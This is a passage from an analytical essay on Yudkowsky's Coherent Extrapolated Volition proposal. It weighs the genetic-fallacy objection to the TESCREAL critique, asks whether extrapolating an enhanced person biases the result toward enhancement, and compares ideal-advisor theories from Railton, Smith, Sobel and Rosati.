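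Brennan objects that Torres infers what everyone in a conversation believes from the assumptions behind it. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, yet Torres tends to treat a person who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Gebru and Torres concede that many people working on AGI don't share these ideologies. This only partly answers the objection, because Brennan is talking about disagreements within the seven movements.

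The objection is strong against claims about the bundle but weaker as a defense of CEV. Yudkowsky described his own transhumanism, so a critic of CEV doesn't need to infer it from his associates. Brennan's concession may even help the critic, because if people who mostly talk to one another stop noticing their assumptions, a procedure that one of them writes for the others may contain assumptions that none of them noticed.

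Brennan also argues that Torres's critique ultimately comes from a complete rejection of technological progress. Torres has called for a halt to technological innovation, so this claim has some basis. But Brennan is inviting readers to discount an argument because of its origins, the mistake that defenders of CEV would accuse Gebru and Torres of making.

Andreessen, by contrast, calls himself a "TESCREAList", according to Prospect. This is no evidence that Yudkowsky, who disagrees with him about so much, accepts everything Gebru and Torres associate with the label.

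### The genetic fallacy

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), an account of the quarrel between AI ethicists and AI alignment researchers, reports that some critics think the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of the alignment agenda. Taken alone, this argument is an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a view true or false, or good or bad, merely by where it came from.

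A standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but other chemists could test the structure regardless of where the idea came from. The influence of a science fiction novel on CEV is no more damaging. It would be the same fallacy to think CEV would be better if Yudkowsky had taken the idea from a more respectable source, such as Sidgwick.

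Chemists, however, could test claims about benzene by experiment, whereas no experiment will show whether a Ruth with extra neurons is a better guide to what Ruth really wants. A clause like that in CEV may rest on little more than its author's judgment that it is an improvement. If so, it is fair to ask how far to trust that judgment, and facts about the author's background may help answer the question.

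Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), illustrates it with a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you learn that you have taken the pill, you know that you would hold this belief whatever had happened at Waterloo, so you need other evidence to tell who won. A sound debunking argument removes one reason for a view but leaves open whether the view is right.

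### A version that avoids the fallacy

A debunking argument against part of a proposal is reasonable when three conditions hold together:

1. The design choice rested on its authors' judgment.
2. People with other values would have chosen differently.
3. Nobody independent checked the choice.

If the authors gave a good argument or evidence for a choice, readers can assess that directly, and the authors' biography doesn't matter. If people with very different values would have made the same choice, the authors' values don't explain it. And if outsiders have examined the choice and found good reasons for it, those reasons hold regardless of what first inspired it.

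The second condition is needed because everyone's judgments have an origin. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen recalls that as a student at Oxford he believed, like most of his fellow students, that there is a sharp difference between truths that hold by the meaning of words and truths that depend on the world. Students at Harvard at the time mostly denied it. Merely having had teachers would not have troubled Cohen, but he was disturbed because he had no reason to think that the arguments he had heard were better than theirs, and he suspected that he would have taken the other side if he had gone to Harvard.

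This test is most clearly needed for CEV's stipulation that "thought faster" includes thinking smarter, for example with more neurons. The stipulation meets the first condition. Yudkowsky says he includes greater intelligence "arbitrarily". His banana example supports giving people more time to think, but they could come up with three ropes and a teddy bear without bigger brains.

The second condition holds only in part. Brandt and Rawls did not add intelligence, and a bioconservative would have had a particular reason to leave it out, since adding it enhances the person whose wishes are to decide whether enhancement is good. The theories of Sidgwick, Firth and Railton show that transhumanists were not the only people who would consult a cleverer judge. But someone who shared Ruth's values would be much less likely to add intelligence without limit and without tying it to a particular fact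 that the person needs to grasp.

The third condition mostly holds for the original proposal. None of the ten questions printed with it is about this stipulation. Bostrom, as a founder of the World Transhumanist Association, was hardly an outsider on this point. The critics in *The New Atlantis* were independent, but they were attacking Yudkowsky's earlier definition of friendly AI. Yudkowsky's restatement on Arbital doesn't list greater intelligence as a separate improvement. That may mean he had second thoughts, but it isn't an independent check because he wrote it himself.

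The debunking argument therefore has some force against the stipulation of greater intelligence. Yudkowsky's finding it natural to include is a weak reason to include it, because almost everyone in his community would have found it natural. Anyone who wants to keep it has to defend it on other grounds, such as that Ruth might need more mental capacity to imagine life after the treatment.

The argument has almost no force against "knew more". Yudkowsky's judgment shaped that clause too, but Sidgwick, Firth and Brandt all made a similar choice, and Ruth would want to know the true risk of the treatment. The inference reported in *Views on AI aren't binary* therefore goes too far. A fact about an author can count against one clause he wrote and hardly count against another, so it can't discredit everything he wrote, let alone a whole field of research.

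Eugenics matters to this argument more as a comparison than as an ancestor. Galton hoped that well-chosen marriages over several generations would produce a "highly-gifted race of men". He and his followers were confident that they could recognize a better human being, and officials who shared their confidence sterilized people against their will. This history is a reason to be wary when a group treats the trait it most admires in itself as an improvement for people in general. That caution would apply to CEV even if Huxley had never written about transhumanism.

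The same test applies to CEV's critics. Suppose a committee of bioconservatives, influenced by Kass, Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas, wrote a rival procedure that kept every simulated person at their present level of intelligence. If they offered no argument for this limit and showed the draft only to one another, a transhumanist could fairly say they had written their own values into it.

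## Whether simulating a smarter person tilts the answer toward enhancement

Even if Yudkowsky added extra intelligence to CEV because everyone around him admired intelligence, a cleverer Ruth might still give the same answer as the real one. According to the procedure charge, her answer would often differ, usually in favour of the treatment.

### The simulated upgrades

Yudkowsky included enhancement in the extrapolation twice, in his stipulation about extra neurons and in his answer to Rovner about "volition-extrapolating upgrades". The upgrades he listed for Rovner sound modest compared with extra neurons, but one of them would give some people more than a human lifespan. It requires growing up for fifty more years, which would make a woman of eighty 130, an age nobody has reached.

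In the later version on Arbital, Yudkowsky no longer mentions neurons, but the simulated people would still know everything the machine knows and think as fast as it does. No human brain could hold all that a superintelligence knows, so the simulated people would be far beyond present human limits.

A person has less say over gains in knowledge and speed of thought than over changes to her character. Atkins suggests to Yudkowsky that a rare individual's vision might be a better goal than the collective's, and might be what most people would want once they were wise and smart enough. Yudkowsky replies that the procedure has to get its idea of wisdom from somebody. He says you can't ask how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier, but you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. The resulting wiser self can then define wisdom again, while the machine tracks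 the growing distance from the original person. So Ruth's own standard decides what counts as wiser, but the machine consults it only after making her simulated self faster and better informed.

The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people exclude some of their desires. If it also covered upgrades, Ruth could use it to refuse the extra neurons, but Yudkowsky explains it only in terms of desires and aspects of personality.

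### The argument for bias

None of the critics discussed so far sets out the procedure charge in full, but it can be reconstructed from these passages:

1. The procedure consults an enhanced version of the person.
2. Being enhanced changes what a person values.
3. The change tends to favour enhancement.
4. The change does not correct an error.

If all four premises are true, the procedure is biased toward enhancement. The fourth is needed because a change of mind that comes from learning something isn't a sign of bias, as when Ruth sees the medical figures and drops her exaggerated fear of the treatment. A *standpoint effect*, by contrast, is a change of preference that the simulated extra ability causes by itself, without correcting an error.

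The following formula keeps the two kinds of change apart. Like Ruth, it is invented for illustration, and so are its numbers.

Approval = b + e·i + d·s

A simulated person accepts the treatment if her approval is above zero and refuses it if it is below zero. Her present attitude is b. The effect of correcting her errors is e, and i is 1 if the machine corrects them and 0 if it doesn't. The simulation adds s units of ability, and each unit has a standpoint effect of d. For Ruth, let b be −2 and e be 1.

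| Ruth's condition | Calculation | Approval | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she is now | −2 | −2 | Refuses |
| Errors corrected | −2 + 1 | −1 | Refuses |
| Errors corrected, s = 4, d = 0.5 | −2 + 1 + 2 | +1 | Accepts |
| Errors corrected, s = 4, d = −0.25 | −2 + 1 − 1 | −2 | Refuses |

The charge therefore requires d to be positive, but not large. Ruth changes her answer once s exceeds 2 if d is 0.5, and once s exceeds 100 if d is 0.01. Yudkowsky sets no upper limit on added neurons, so even a tiny effect could eventually reverse her refusal, unless the effect levelled off or the machine gave such a distant wish too little weight to act on.

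The effect may also differ from person to person. Suppose ten people like Ruth would refuse by one point once informed, and ten others would accept by one point. If d is 0.5 for everybody, four units of ability make all twenty accept. Now suppose d is 0.5 for half of each group and −0.5 for the other half. Ten people accept and ten refuse, as they would with information alone, so the procedure has no overall tilt toward enhancement. But ten of the twenty have switched sides, so the procedure gives the wrong answer for half the individuals.

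CEV's coherence requirement wouldn't detect an effect that everyone shared. Yudkowsky expects faster thinking to increase agreement because some disagreements come from poor reasoning. But if d is 0.5 for all twenty people, they agree only because the same upgrade pushed them in the same direction. The machine would still find the strong agreement and lack of opposition it needs before it may act.

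### Whether the upgrades would change her values

A defender of Yudkowsky's CEV proposal could deny that the machine has to consult anyone enhanced. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* illustrates the basic method with the example of a person about to drink a glass of bleach. The machine models how this person makes decisions and separates their basic values from their beliefs about the world. It then replaces those beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and runs the model again, and the simulated person chooses water.

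This procedure doesn't make the person smarter, so s stays at zero. If every extrapolation worked this way, the charge's first premise would be false. But the commenter expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and also mentions running the decision process for longer and perhaps letting it modify itself. The method is easiest to apply when a person has one clear goal and one false belief, and Ruth's feelings about depending on her relatives don't fit that pattern. The first premise does accurately describe the 2004 paper.

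The evidence for the second premise is indirect, since nobody has enhanced a person to this degree, but people on both sides accept it. Yudkowsky's example of future selves who adore cheesecake for incomprehensible reasons presupposes that large upgrades can bring new values. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, a critic of radical enhancement, argues that such enhancement would change what people care about. Smaller upgrades might only make people better at getting what they already want, as in the banana example. The more ability the machine adds, the harder it is to assume that people's values would stay the same.

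### Which way the change would go

John Stuart Mill gave a reason to expect d to be positive. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he claims that no intelligent person would consent to become a fool, even if convinced that fools are more satisfied with their lives. He adds that only the intelligent person knows both sides of the comparison. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits Mill with helping to inspire later theories that define a person's good by informed desire.

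If Mill is right about what intelligent people would say, Ruth would want to keep a prodigy's memory once she had it. But this might be because she understands its value or merely because it is now hers. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that people typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose the treatment gives Ruth a gain in ability worth 3 points but a loss of closeness to her relatives worth 4, so she is better off without it. Once enhanced, she could regain the 4 points of closeness by going back, but if she counts losses double, giving up the ability would count as a loss of 6, so she stays enhanced.

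The same habit can mislead the real Ruth. If the treatment took away only 2 points of closeness, it would be worth having, but she would count that loss as 4 and refuse. Each version of her tends to prefer the life she already has. This gives some support to the third premise, but it also means that Ruth's present refusal may be similarly distorted, and an impartial procedure would have to correct for that too.

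The change could also go the other way, making d negative. A cleverer Ruth might see more clearly how much needing help had strengthened her friendships, or she might find that nobody she loved could follow her conversation any more. A designer could test for the effect by running the extrapolation with and without the added ability, but nobody has run either version, so the sign of d remains a guess. Mill's argument and the tendency to cling to what one has make a positive value somewhat more likely, at least when the question is whether she would want to keep abilities she already has.

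### Whether the change corrects an error

Yudkowsky suggests a reason to regard the change as a correction. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would treat Fred's predictable regret after modifying himself like his regret on learning that the diamond was in box B. By this reasoning, if Ruth took the treatment and then regretted her earlier refusal, she would have discovered a mistake, as Fred does when he learns where the diamond is.

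The comparison is convincing in Fred's case because he already hopes to stop hating people, and the modified Fred meets that standard. Ruth has no corresponding wish to be cleverer, so her later approval comes from a standard she may not have held before. Approval after a change can also be worthless as evidence. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, evidently Yudkowsky because he calls his imagined addicted self "Eliezer", observes that as an addict he would think heroin an excellent idea. He does not want his volition to count this as a reason to give him heroin, and would rather possible future experiences be judged by his current values. If Ruth applied the same rule, she would judge the treatment by her present values.

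Unlike an addiction, some added ability might help Ruth see what she is choosing between. Sobel's work offers a way to tell when it does. He is answering the philosopher David Enoch, who compares idealization to putting a fresh battery in a watch. The battery helps only because there is already a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, improving the watch would be pointless. Enoch argues that, likewise, people who think a person's desires determine what is good for her have no good reason to improve those desires first, unless they already have some other idea of what the right answer is.

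Sobel replies that the idealized person can be right or wrong about what each option would be like to live. A desire based on a false picture isn't really a desire for the option as it is. In his example, someone testing which ice cream a person likes best can vary the order of tasting and have the person cleanse their palate between flavours. These precautions make sense even if nobody knows beforehand which flavour the person will prefer.

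By this standard, extra memory or imagination is justified to the extent that it makes Ruth's forecast more accurate. In the invented numbers, four units of ability raised her approval from −1 to +1. Suppose 1.5 of those 2 points come from being able to imagine life after the treatment. Those points correct an error and bring her approval to +0.5 on their own, so her acceptance is fair. If only 0.5 points come from better imagination, her corrected answer is −0.5, a refusal, and the standpoint effect turns it into an acceptance.

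The fourth premise is therefore probably true of only some of the change, and nobody knows how much. Yudkowsky's stipulation does not separate that part from the rest.

Sobel also doubts that the philosophers who idealized desires were rigging the result, since anyone who wanted particular answers would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose answers are so hard to predict. The same could be said of Yudkowsky. This is a fair defence against an accusation of cheating, but the procedure charge is that the method itself favours enhancement, which it could do even if its designer didn't intend it to and couldn't predict its answers.

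### An adviser who need not recommend her own condition

The main reply to the charge is that a cleverer Ruth might like being clever and still advise the real Ruth to decline. Railton's definition of what is good for a person, in *Moral Realism* (1986), allows for this. He imagines giving a person, A, "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and complete information about himself and his circumstances, which turns him into A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances, not what A+ wants for himself.

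His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, despite knowing how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Nothing in the example suggests that Lonnie also needs his adviser's boundless powers.

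The philosopher Michael Smith later turned this into a general distinction between two ways of using an idealized person. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) explains it with Smith's example of a squash player who is so angry after a humiliating defeat that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. On the *example model*, she has reason to do what a fully rational version of her would want to do, which is to walk over and shake hands. But if the real player goes near her opponent, she won't be able to stop herself from hitting her. On the *advice model*, she has reason to do what her rational self would want *her* to do in her current state, which is to leave the court and calm down.

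The example model also has trouble with reasons that people have only because they fall short of the ideal. An ignorant person may have good reason to seek information, but a fully informed one wants no more of it. Enhancement raises the same difficulty because the cleverer Ruth has no use for a treatment that would give her abilities she already has. The machine therefore cannot infer from what she wants for herself whether to treat the real Ruth. A critic who relies on the example model has to ask a different question, such as whether the cleverer Ruth would want to keep her abilities.

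CEV's wording fits the example model better. Yudkowsky defines the volition as "our wish if we knew more" and so on, describes his own answer to moral questions as "that reply which I would give", and tells Rovner that the machine would estimate what a person's opinion would be. All three descriptions refer to the improved person's own view. Railton asks the improved person to imagine being back in the present person's position, but Yudkowsky doesn't ask for this in any of them.

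Some of his other passages are closer to advice. He writes that our distant future selves should have a strong ability to tell us that we are about to do something we will regret. The improved people's wishes are also about what a machine should do in the actual world, where nobody has been improved. But this makes matters worse for Ruth, because a cleverer self who judged by her own new values would be deciding what happens to someone who doesn't share them.

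### How far an advice model would help

If Yudkowsky rewrote CEV to follow Railton's wording, the effect on Ruth would depend on which of her desires the adviser had to accept as part of her situation. Tubert proposes a rule based on whether a desire is *motivated*, meaning that it depends on other desires through reasoning. For example, a man wants to drink from a glass because he wants gin and believes the glass contains it. If it actually contains petrol, his adviser can ignore this desire. But the adviser has to treat an *unmotivated* desire, which depends on no other desire, as a fixed fact about the person, as with a sudden craving for pickles.

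If Ruth's wish to share her relatives' limits is unmotivated, meaning that it rests on no further desire, Tubert's rule protects it, and the adviser has to find what is best for a woman who has that wish. If she wants to share those limits only because she believes it pleases her relatives, the adviser may discard the wish on learning that they would rather she took the treatment. The rule fits her case well, but it would also protect Fred's hatred of Steve if that hatred is unmotivated. A version of CEV that used Tubert's rule would need an exception for desires that people want to lose, as Fred does. The exception wouldn't affect Ruth, because she doesn't want to lose her wish.

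Under the advice model, an adviser can still recommend enhancement. In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a commenter responds to Sobel's suggestion that an idealized self, after experiencing something close to perfection, might think its ordinary counterpart so limited as to be better off dead. The commenter says the "obvious advice" would be to uplift the ordinary human to the idealized self's level. This is kinder than Sobel's possibility, but the commenter assumes that an ordinary life can only gain from the change.

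In a footnote, Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside, and that giving someone the powers needed to judge their interests may "perturb" their psychology and alter what one is trying to observe. He is describing a standpoint effect, though he doesn't use the term. He can treat it as a measurement problem that calls for caution because, in his theory, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and the adviser's wish only reflects those facts. If the adviser's new powers distort the wish, the wish is mistaken. CEV has no comparable standard outside the extrapolation, so the machine acts on the wish it calculates, even if that wish is distorted, unless the Last Judge stops it.

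People are also free to ignore ordinary advice. *Good advice and rational action* (2000), a criticism of Smith's model, argues that people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise and take advice only from other people. A machine might calculate what Ruth's rational self would say, but Yudkowsky guesses that CEV would harm people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning. Ruth would then never hear the advice. Among humans, he thinks that if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He applies different precautions to a superintelligent machine, so the real Ruth's disagreement would not necessarily settle the question.

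### Judging a life one no longer leads

Even a well-meaning adviser needs to know what it is like to live the real Ruth's life. Two philosophers have doubted that an idealized self could know this. Connie Rosati published her objections in the journal *Ethics* in 1995, and Norlin (1995) summarized them in a review.

Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and that an adviser with new emotional capacities may care about other things. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them, and may then want her to stop. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what her adviser wants. Norlin offers the comparison that a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

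In a related argument, Rosati says that theories of this kind identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that such ideals can be among a person's motives. CEV's clause about the people we wish we were already does something similar. If Ruth's ideal is to be someone who needs her neighbours, that clause includes the ideal in her volition. However, the clause about thinking faster may have changed the Ruth who holds the ideal.

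Rosati also doubts that one adviser could compare very different lives. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream can taste both and remain the same person, but choosing between a life of sympathy and one of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to lose. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change so much from one to the other that they would have no stable personality on which to base a preference.

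Sobel, who raised a similar doubt in 1994, restates it with the example of a first kiss. An idealized person who had experienced many possible first kisses could no longer experience another as someone who had never been kissed. This matters because Sobel's own defence of idealization depends on accurate forecasts, and he concedes that an idealization that cannot provide them loses its best justification. His example also creates a difficulty for Railton, who suggests that a large change in belief might be made up of many small ones, provided that their order makes no difference in the end. He calls this "a big 'if'", and the order plainly does matter with first kisses.

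The enhanced Ruth faces the same obstacle. She can remember forgetting birthdays and her sister reminding her, but she can no longer need the reminders, and needing them was part of what the real Ruth valued. If the machine removed her improved memory so that she could appreciate this again, it would also remove the ability that was supposed to make her a better judge.

The commenter who imagined himself as a heroin addict has a way around this. The machine would give the idealized self an accurate, abstract model of the original person, including how that person would react to each possible life, so the idealized self would not have to live those lives. The model might record how much Ruth enjoys being reminded. But Rosati's question about the woman without empathy applies here too, with the positions reversed, because the model might not give Ruth's adviser any reason to care about that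 enjoyment.

Norlin finds that Rosati shows such an adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't prove that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require *complete* information. She might accept a theory that required only as much information as the person could know. A procedure with this limit would add no neurons and so could have no standpoint effect. But Ruth would then have to judge life after the treatment without ever having had the abilities it gives, and Mill's remark about knowing only one side of the comparison would apply to her.

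## Whether the authors assume that idealized people would want enhancement

An author may propose a procedure that leaves Ruth's answer open and still be fairly sure what she will say. An author who favours enhancement can build it into the machine's target, so that the machine pursues it whatever people would want. The author can instead predict that idealized people would choose enhancement, or only hope that they will.

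An author rigs the extrapolation if he builds a desire for enhancement into it, but not if he only predicts or hopes that idealized people would want enhancement. The prediction can still do harm, because an author who expects nobody to refuse enhancement may not think to protect those who do. It also matters whether he has reasons for the prediction, since the outcome charge is that the authors *assume* what idealized people want.

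### Values that people do not yet recognize

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003), published the year before CEV, comes closest to explicitly linking idealized preference and enhancement. It borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis. In Bostrom's summary, something is a value for you if and only if you would want to want it, supposing you were perfectly acquainted with it and were thinking about it as clearly as possible. To want to want something is to wish you cared about it, as a man who finds opera boring may wish he enjoyed it. Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) requires imaginative acquaintance, which means vividly picturing what having the thing would be like.

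Bostrom uses the theory to argue that people can pursue posthuman goods without giving up their present values. His argument can be set out like this:

1. A thing is a value for you if you would want to want it when fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible.
2. Present humans lack the senses or mental powers needed for full acquaintance with some posthuman goods.
3. With full acquaintance, you would want to want some of these goods.
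4. So some posthuman goods are already values for you, even if you don't want them now.

Bostrom claims only that this may well be true of some posthuman goods. The prediction about idealized people is in the third premise, and Lewis's theory doesn't support it. Suppose the treatment would let Ruth hear harmonies that no human can hear. Once she knew them fully, she might wish to love them, or they might not move her at all. Under Lewis's theory, her reaction would settle whether the harmonies are a value for her, but the theory doesn't predict what her reaction would be.

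Even if the third premise is true, it doesn't follow that Ruth would choose the treatment. She might want to want the harmonies but care more about needing her sister's reminders. The argument also works in reverse, since a person enhanced from birth might never have been fully acquainted with the good of depending on others, which might be a value for them without their knowing it.

Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), quotes a firmer prediction that Bostrom made in 2007, that if we examine our own values carefully, we will find some that we could fully realize only with posthuman capacities. This prediction is again about some of our values, not about what anyone would choose overall. Bostrom also wants real people to make the choice, and Vaccari quotes him as saying that individuals should have "broad discretion" over which enhancement technologies they apply to themselves.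 A transhumanist who holds this view can expect Ruth to change her mind about enhancement and still let her refuse it.

### Vaccari's objection

Vaccari argues that nobody can show that becoming posthuman would benefit us, and rejects each of the four theories of value that Bostrom uses to try to show it. One difficulty is that a benefit can count as a reason only if we can understand it. Even if I have never tried kite-surfing, I can agree to try it for reasons I already understand, such as that it is safe and that I like flying. I have no such reason to pursue a posthuman good that no human can picture.

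Bostrom could reply, following Lewis, that something can be a value for me before I can see why. This defends the claim that the good is a value, but it doesn't give Ruth a reason she could use in deciding about the treatment. In Yudkowsky's terms, the wish for such a good lies at long distance, and he hoped that wishes at that distance would carry little weight as instructions.

Another difficulty is that posthumanity would be the combined result of countless choices by people with different values, so someone who agrees to it doesn't know what they are agreeing to. Vaccari argues that Bostrom contradicts himself by needing the values behind enhancement to be widely shared, so that pursuing them is legitimate, while also wanting people to be free to act on very different values. Vaccari cites Russell Powell's argument that cultures would not all use genetic engineering in the same way, because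 they have no common idea of a good life. If idealized people disagreed as much as Powell expects real people to, CEV would yield no coherent wish for enhancement, and so no instruction to enhance anyone.

The objection is stronger against a goal for the whole species than against particular improvements. People can understand the benefit of twenty more years of good health, and Vaccari is not trying to show that enhancement is undesirable. Vaccari also points out that bioconservatives who expect posthumanity to be dreadful rely on the same kind of argument, so the objection applies to their forecast too. In both cases, the proper response is to be less confident about what people would want at the end of a long extrapolation.

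### Enhancement as ordinary humanism

Yudkowsky thinks the forecast that idealized people would want enhancement doesn't depend on exotic values. In *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), he begins with a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway track and a 45-year-old man with a debilitating disease. Nearly everyone would save the girl and cure the man. Yudkowsky bases these judgments on a general principle that life and health are good and that death and sickness are bad. He argues that, by the same principle, we should save a 95-year-old from dying of old age, if we can, and restore a sickly 120-year-old to full vigour. Anyone who disagrees, he argues, has to name an age at which life stops being good and explain why it stops there. He concludes that transhumanism is simpler than ordinary humanism because it has no such cutoff.

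The essay is the best evidence that Yudkowsky expected idealized people to favour enhancement, although he published it three years after CEV and doesn't discuss extrapolation in it. If opposition to longer life is an arbitrary exception to values people already hold, we should expect people who thought more clearly to drop it. He argues for this view rather than just assuming it. Porter notes that transhumanists have an obvious motive for claiming continuity with respected traditions, because the claim reassures people who fear a break between humans and posthumans, but this motive doesn't weaken the argument.

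The argument is convincing for survival and health. People rarely think a disease worth curing at 45 is worth having at 95, and those who say they would refuse a longer life often picture a longer old age. The argument is less convincing for intelligence, which Yudkowsky treats in the same way. He imagines a nine-year-old boy whose IQ will drop from 120 to 110 unless someone protects him from lead or a brain disease. It would be good to protect him. Yudkowsky then asks whether it would be good to raise the IQ of the boy's sister from 110 to 120, assuming no side effects. He argues that we should raise hers if 120 is better than 110, and lower the boy's if 110 is better.

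This leaves out the possibility that losing an ability is worse than never having had it. The boy and his sister may each have friendships and plans that depend on how their minds work now. Someone who wants to protect both children from unwanted change is not making an arbitrary exception. Most people would probably still accept ten extra points for the sister, but they could accept them without thinking that every further gain would be good.

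Other goods don't increase steadily with ability. Someone who remembered every quarrel in perfect detail might find it harder to forgive. Yudkowsky counts challenge among the goods that have no upper limit, but a chess player who sees the best move at once gets no challenge from chess and has to find a harder game. Ruth's reason for refusing depends on how her abilities compare with her relatives'. She could lose most of what she values by taking the treatment alone, but she might keep some of it if they all took it together. She doesn't think that a worse memory is better in general, and she doesn't want to make a prodigy forgetful, so the question about the two siblings doesn't show that she is inconsistent.

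Yudkowsky's own 2004 paper also gives a reason to distrust such a short principle. He warns against giving an AI a brief list of moral rules because human psychology has hundreds of drives. Even if ten rules captured ten of those drives, the machine would ignore the other two hundred or so, and people would scream wherever it did. He doesn't propose programming "life is good" into a machine, but if ten principles leave out most of what people care about, a principle about life, health and intelligence may leave out what Ruth cares about too.

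### What Yudkowsky expected in 2004

In the CEV paper, Yudkowsky suggests that humankind's extrapolated volition should choose a few background rules for the world, which people would experience as laws of nature rather than legislation. One of the present rules is that people age, weaken, lose neurons and die, which he calls "the diametric opposite of what I would prefer".

He is stating his own preference, and he keeps all such rules out of the initial dynamic, partly because they "are guesses". The example still shows how such a hope could affect people who refuse enhancement. A person can decline an anti-ageing drug, but if a law of nature stopped everyone from ageing, anyone who wanted to grow old with their friends would need an exemption.

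Another passage looks more like a prediction. Yudkowsky wants the procedure to find present practices that people will one day regard as crimes against humanity, as they now regard slavery. His candidates include schooling for children, the caging of chimpanzees, ignorance of basic physics, and "living without access to sandestins". Sandestins are magical beings that wizards command in Jack Vance's fantasy novels, so here they stand for servants that can do almost anything.

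He offers these only as possibilities, and the one about sandestins isn't about enhancement in the sense at issue here. A sandestin could carry Ruth's water without changing her mind or body, and someone who has access to one doesn't have to use it. Ignorance of physics is closer to her situation, because Yudkowsky suggests that an ordinary limit on what people know might turn out to be a terrible wrong. But a school could remedy that ignorance, though he suggests that schools might turn out to be a crime too.

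Yudkowsky comes closer to making this assumption when he explains how humanity would stay in charge of its future. He expects direct voting to replace the extrapolation once people "know enough, are smart enough, experienced enough, wise enough" for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, a person's actual decision counts for something, but the extrapolation may override it. A good education and a long life could be enough to meet this standard. But Yudkowsky doesn't discuss someone who stays as she is. If the machine calculated that a wiser Ruth would accept the treatment while the real Ruth kept refusing, her refusal would show that she was not yet ready to decide for herself.

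### His reluctance to decide for everyone

Elsewhere in the same paper, Yudkowsky is much more cautious. When Rovner says he is worried about coercion, Yudkowsky replies that his one piece of advice for humanity after the Singularity would be "Take it sloooow". He adds that he is now a lot more careful with his "Humanity points" and that people may call him a "neanderthal conservative". The points are a joke from role-playing games such as *Cyberpunk*, where characters lose humanity when they get machine parts.

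This helps Ruth less than it seems to. Someone who advises people to change slowly usually expects them to change. Yudkowsky also gives this advice while defending room for some effects on people without their consent, because removing all such effects would destroy much of human nature. He wants to protect human nature from rapid change, which is a different aim from protecting each person's right to refuse.

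His refusal to write outcomes into the machine is better evidence that he did not build enhancement in. He tells Rovner that "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce", and he asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to build a safe superintelligence and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. He would not want them to program the machine to spread Islam, and they would not want him to program it with his values. He resolves to follow the same advice he would give them. By this test, a transhumanist should not write enhancement into the machine's target either.

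But he allows the programmers some choice. If they can't accept what CEV would do, they may switch it off and try another procedure, such as extrapolating an idealized generic human with an initial push toward altruism. He would permit about three tries, which he equates to "1.6 bits of influence over the future" (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and the base-2 logarithm of 3 is about 1.6).

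That is more influence than it sounds. If three procedures each had an independent, even chance of favouring enhancement, programmers who kept trying until one of them did would get their way seven times out of eight. Yudkowsky sees the danger, since he would sternly warn the al-Qaeda programmers not to check whether humanity had followed Islam. The same warning would apply to his own team if they wanted to reject a result because it left people unenhanced, but they would have to follow it voluntarily.

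The fees Yudkowsky set for arguing about CEV's output discouraged his supporters from filling the future with their favourite technologies. Pointing out a problem was free, but he promised to bill anyone who used the words "which could be a problem if" to introduce speculation. Someone who wanted to warn the mailing list that CEV might enhance people like Ruth could hardly have done so without such a phrase. If he and his readers did share an expectation about enhancement, the rule made it harder to point out.

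Four years later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky explicitly separates his hopes from his design. He pictures a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when people no longer need it, but says he is "barred from programming any such consideration directly into a Friendly AI". Robin Hanson objected in the comments that wanting whatever a fair procedure chooses is still Yudkowsky's own preference, and that many people would see his attempt to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into three equal shares has shown that he values fairness, but is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie.

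Hanson is right that a procedure expresses its author's values, and the added neurons may be an example. But Yudkowsky admits to imposing only a way of reaching a decision, and none of these texts requires the machine to pursue enhancement if people's extrapolated wishes oppose it.

### Warnings about altering minds

Yudkowsky later became more worried about the upgrades themselves. In *Growing Up is Hard* (2009), he draws on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's account of Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that makes people exceptionally sociable and often fluent in speech, but leaves many unable to learn basic arithmetic. Deacon attributes some of this to a disproportionately large frontal cortex. Yudkowsky concludes that enlarging one part of a brain changes which signals dominate, and so can change a person's emotions and character as well as adding computing power. He also cites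 "Algernon's Law", which holds that any simple, major improvement to human intelligence must have had some evolutionary disadvantage, since evolution would otherwise probably have made it already.

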